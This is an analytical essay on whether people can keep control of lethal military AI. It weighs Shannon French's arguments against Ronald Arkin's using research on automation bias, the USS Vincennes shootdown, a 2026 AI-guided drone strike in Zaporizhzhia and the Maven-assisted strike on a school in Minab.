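The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, because robots feel neither fear nor rage. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he cites surveys in which military personnel admit to unethical views about obeying those laws. He argues that fear and rage can overcome even trained soldiers, and that it is "unrealistic" to expect normal human beings to keep to the laws amid the horror of battle.

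French replies that this claim is hard to test because Arkin compares imperfect humans with "theoretical future robots". She admits that soldiers break the laws of war more often than anyone would like, but says such crimes are clearly the exception in disciplined units. She also thinks research into the causes of these crimes can improve training, and cites Talbert and Wolfendale's *War Crimes*.

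That book supplies a stronger reply than French's. If it is right that crimes in the heat of battle are rare compared with organized torture and massacre, then a calm temperament is a poor safeguard. A robot would carry out an order for a massacre unless its makers had built it to refuse, and a government that wanted the massacre could remove that feature.

French also objects to counting errors without asking what kind they are. She argues that it would be wrong to use a triage system that consistently underestimated the chances of patients of a particular race, even if it made fewer mistakes than human medics.

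French's example of human restraint is Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine who commanded a tank unit in Somalia in 1992. He had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit came within range, the tanks' turrets turned toward it. His men urgently asked to fire first, and his superiors on the radio also wanted him to attack. Campbell refused, perhaps because the turrets' movement looked slightly wrong. Then the hatches opened, and Somali children climbed out and ran home. The crews had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing inside.

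Campbell could probably have fired without breaking the laws of war, so a robot that obeyed those laws perfectly might have killed the children. This makes him a better example than a soldier who merely followed the rules. But a tank with nobody inside could wait until someone shot at it without risking soldiers' lives, unless there were infantrymen beside it, as there were beside Campbell's tank.

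One story cannot show how often people hold their fire, and sometimes they don't. French and Lindsay discuss Haditha, in Iraq, where Marines who had just lost a comrade killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how often soldiers and machines kill civilians in similar conditions.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Autonomous weapons are no longer theoretical. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна reported two dead and nine wounded that day (*Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені*, 2026), and the death toll later rose to three. In August, The New York Times reported that AI alone had guided the drone that killed them.

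According to the newspaper's evidence, as summarized in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the drone that struck the city held terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of target the drone would attack. Investigators believe that an operator sends such a drone toward a place, such as a gas station, and the drone then picks out an object there, such as a propane tank.

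According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), this drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

This account depends on Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the one that killed the three civilians. The missing antennas are still strong evidence, because an operator could not have steered the drone by radio without an antenna.

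The strike does not settle the dispute between Arkin and French. Arkin wants robots that obey the laws of war, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone designed this drone to do so. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) writes that the civilians were not the target, but that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules for such weapons, but in November 2026 governments at the UN pledged only to hold further talks, aiming to develop rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

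Somebody chose a gas station in a city and sent drones there that he could not call back, so the strike is not a clear case of a moral vacuum either, even if perhaps nobody chose to kill those three people. It fits French's oldest worry better. Unlike drone crews in Nevada, who watch the people they kill, whoever launched these drones received no pictures from them and may never have learned who died.

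## Can people stay in charge when a machine advises them whom to attack?

Most military AI sorts information and suggests targets or plans, and a person decides what to do with them. French ends *War and Technology* by insisting that people stay in the loop in decisions about who lives and who dies, but she does not think a person's approval is enough. An officer who must approve every attack may come to approve whatever the machine suggests.

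### Automation bias

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when better evidence contradicts it. French and Lindsay take their main evidence from aviation research of the 1990s. In a study led by the psychologist Linda Skitka, people flew a simulator, some with an automated aid that warned of problems. The researchers told those with the aid that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were completely accurate, but they still noticed only 59 percent of the problems the aid failed to announce, compared with 97 percent for people without it.

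Skitka's volunteers failed to act because no warning had come, whereas flight crews in a small 1992 NASA study acted on bad advice. An electronic checklist suggested shutting down one engine because of fire damage, but the ordinary instruments indicated that the other engine was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the less damaged engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Cockpit recordings showed that the crews with the electronic checklist discussed much less information before deciding.

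These results are about thirty years old, and nobody in the simulators was choosing whom to kill. Newer evidence from a military academy is more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for a group of 702 young people from nine countries who had been to university. Both percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent.

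The cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about as often as the public did. But this figure counts anyone who kept their first answer, so it is poor evidence that the cadets distrusted the machine.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. But the gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

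The result is harder to apply to war, because everyone in the experiment had to commit to an answer before hearing the advice. An officer who receives a list of targets from a machine has no first answer of his own to defend. The experiment also could not test for the failure in Skitka's study, where people overlooked what the machine left out.

More accurate machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation that was sometimes unreliable. People have little reason to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right.

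### The USS Vincennes

French and Lindsay's main example from war is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis radar system misidentified the plane as an F-14 fighter, and that none of the eighteen command crew members disagreed with the computer.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) came close to the opposite conclusion. It found that Aegis had collected accurate data and that the system left people to identify aircraft types. Aegis showed the airliner climbing steadily while crew members were telling the captain that it was descending. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. One officer jumped up and said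 that the plane might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

According to *The Fog of War* (Cox 2018), a US Navy history, the mistake began when an operator picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground at the same airport, and assigned it to the airliner. Later the captain asked about the plane by its track number, but the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet, which, unlike the airliner, was descending. So the system's design contributed to the disaster, even though its radar was right. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's advice and say that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian, but Aegis could not identify it at all.

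Automation bias may have occurred on another ship, the frigate USS Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, judged that the plane was an airliner because it was climbing and gave off none of an F-14's electronic signals. According to Cox, he did not share this assessment because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than his own. This example supports French's argument better than the version of the story she tells.

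French and Lindsay also mention an incident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, citing the writer Peter Singer. American Patriot missiles shot down two allied planes that the system had mistaken for Iraqi rockets. The soldiers could veto the system's decision, but according to Singer they were unwilling to overrule what they saw as a computer's better judgment.

### The option generator

French and Lindsay would let armies use AI in decisions, but only as an option generator, which offers people several courses of action and never decides or recommends only one. They argue that as soon as a system presents a single option, "it becomes the voice of authority", and the people using it will tend to obey. The system could set out each option's advantages and drawbacks, and remind soldiers of the laws of war and their rules of engagement. But people would have to interpret those rules, and they must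 remain free to decide that a lawful act is still wrong.

French and Lindsay hope such a system could counteract some effects of stress. A frightened soldier may think he has only two choices when there are others, or concentrate on the immediate threat and forget the wider mission. French and Lindsay also think the system could provide a dissenting voice. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which an authority figure told people to hurt a stranger, some people stopped obeying once somebody else questioned what they were doing.

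They apply the idea to the Marines' killing of civilians at Haditha. Mitt Regan and Kevin Mullaney, who both taught at the Naval Academy, analyzed one minute of the incident and found that the Marines, in their emotional state after losing a comrade, had missed visual cues about a civilian car. For example, it was riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. An AI system might have scanned the scene and reported that the car seemed to be civilian and was not carrying a heavy load. It might then have announced "likely civilians detected" and added that nobody was shooting at the Marines and that their rules did not allow them to fire first.

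The announcement might have helped more if the Marines had misjudged the car than if they wanted revenge. A Marine who already knows he is aiming at unarmed people learns nothing from it, though the reminder might still make him reconsider. The example is also hard to reconcile with French and Lindsay's own rules. The system is most useful here when it acts least like an option generator, leaving the Marines only one acceptable course of action, which is to hold their fire. Saying that the rules forbid firing in this situation also requires interpreting them.

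### "59 percent likely hostile"

French takes her example of a bad adviser from an article by Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson. They imagine a soldier whose screen shows three men a kilometer ahead and coming closer. Based on their location, activity and appearance, the software gives them a 59 percent chance of being hostile. It then offers him the choice to investigate further, pass the track to a drone, or arrange a strike. Eichler and Thompson recognize that a soldier may treat 59 percent as certainty, so they recommend training in statistics and algorithms. French thinks training misses the point. She would let the software report where the men are and what they are doing, but not label them hostile, even with a percentage attached.

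Some evidence supports her view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a computer's score did not make people's decisions more accurate. They anchored on the number, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew. On the Vincennes, people rather than a machine called the airliner an F-14, but the inquiry suspected that one of them then unconsciously distorted new information to fit the label.

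However, French and Lindsay's own system would label people too. "Likely civilians detected" is an uncertain judgment, just like "59 percent likely hostile". French does not discuss the inconsistency, but she says she wants systems to lean toward assuming that someone is a civilian. Mislabeling a civilian as hostile can get an innocent person killed. If a system mistakes an enemy for a civilian, the enemy gains an advantage, but soldiers can still shoot back if he attacks. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions similarly requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

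This is a good reason to treat the two labels differently, but doing so has drawbacks. Some soldiers would die because they waited. French warns that enemies will learn to fool a new system after one or two uses, and fighters who knew what the software counted as civilian could imitate it. If the system usually announces civilians, a soldier who hears nothing may also assume there are none and feel free to fire, much as Skitka's volunteers missed problems when no warning came. And a system that relies on automation bias to save lives is not "neutral", which is how French and Lindsay say it should present information.

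Offering several options doesn't solve the problem either. Eichler and Thompson's display already offers three, so it satisfies French and Lindsay's central rule. But a machine that generates the list also determines which options are left out, and people are bad at noticing what a machine has omitted. Colonel Campbell, facing the tanks in Somalia, chose to wait. If a screen had offered him three ways to attack, he would have had to think of waiting on his own. People in a hurry may also take the first option listed.

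French and Lindsay cite no experiment that compares a list of options with a single recommendation. Armies are building systems to advise commanders anyway. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) describes a US Army project to generate and evaluate courses of action for commanders during live operations, and reports both benefits and practical limits in early experiments. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution against assuming that a system supports human decisions just because it is called a "support" system. The Pentagon's buying rules may not identify a system that fails to support them. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), the Pentagon's software pathway has no fixed mechanism to verify, before a program leaves the planning phase, that a targeting AI makes meaningful human oversight possible.

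The West Point experiment suggests another safeguard, which is to make people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This would take time and would work only when people have enough information to form a judgment.

### How French's claims about AI have aged

French supports her warnings with claims, written by 2022, about what AI could not do. She says a child who has seen only cartoon turtles can recognize a real one at the zoo, but an AI system could not. Students at MIT had made Google's image software mistake a cat for a bowl of guacamole, and a turtle for a rifle. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Too many of the graduate students who saw its results trusted it until they learned how it worked. French also wrote that AI was nowhere near thinking like a human, and that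 salespeople were promising things it would not do "for decades, if ever".

Some of this is out of date. Current models that handle both images and text can recognize a turtle in a cartoon or a photograph, and they can do many kinds of work they weren't specifically trained for. One of them, Anthropic's Claude, was part of the US military's targeting system in 2026. French was too confident that such flexibility was far off, and arguments against military AI that depend on its limited abilities get weaker every year.

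Her warnings about unreliable recognition have held up better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses vision-language models to reveal systematic mistakes in image classification under real-world conditions. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) cites evidence from aerial monitoring that accuracy alone is not enough to judge such models, because they can give wrong answers with high confidence or describe things that are not in the image.

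French's point that the kind of error matters as well as the number holds however capable the machines are. Her everyday example is a summer camp that used facial recognition to find photos of each family's children. The software picked out six photos of her child from a large group. Four were right, one showed a different child who looked nothing like hers, and one contained no children. French herself found 61, and could tell from some of them that her child was unwell.

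Newer software would probably make fewer mistakes, but her question would remain: is it worse to mistake a child's toy for a gun than to mistake a carton of cigarettes for a bomb? An army that looks only at the total number of mistakes cannot answer that, and it may not notice that the mistakes are too strange for its soldiers to expect.

But the number of deaths matters too, and French does not say how to weigh it against the kind of mistake that causes them. Suppose soldiers would kill a hundred civilians through ordinary human mistakes, and a machine would kill ten through mistakes no human would make. It would be hard to justify the ninety additional deaths on the grounds that people understood the mistakes behind them.

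### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 tested human approval on a much larger scale. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that runs on Palantir software. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Before the war, twenty people in an Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the Iraq war. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

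On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to the press.

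They agree that the intelligence was out of date. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but reviewers with only the old information had little reason to doubt that it was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The analyst's note did not reach the people who needed it, because the military's systems were not connected.

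Officials and companies disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision to strike the school.

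Palantir could be right about its software, and the officials could also be right about overreliance. A program can work as designed and still pass on a false record, and people can trust the result more than they should. But this may not have been automation bias. The reviewers may have trusted the old intelligence because other people had produced it, and might have made the same mistake with a paper file. Giving them several options would not have helped either if every option came from the same database.

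Minab also raises a problem for the idea of an artificial conscience. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the platform did part of what French and Lindsay want from an adviser by giving people a reason to stop and leaving the decision to them. French and Lindsay do not say what should happen when commanders want to strike faster than anyone can check the warnings.
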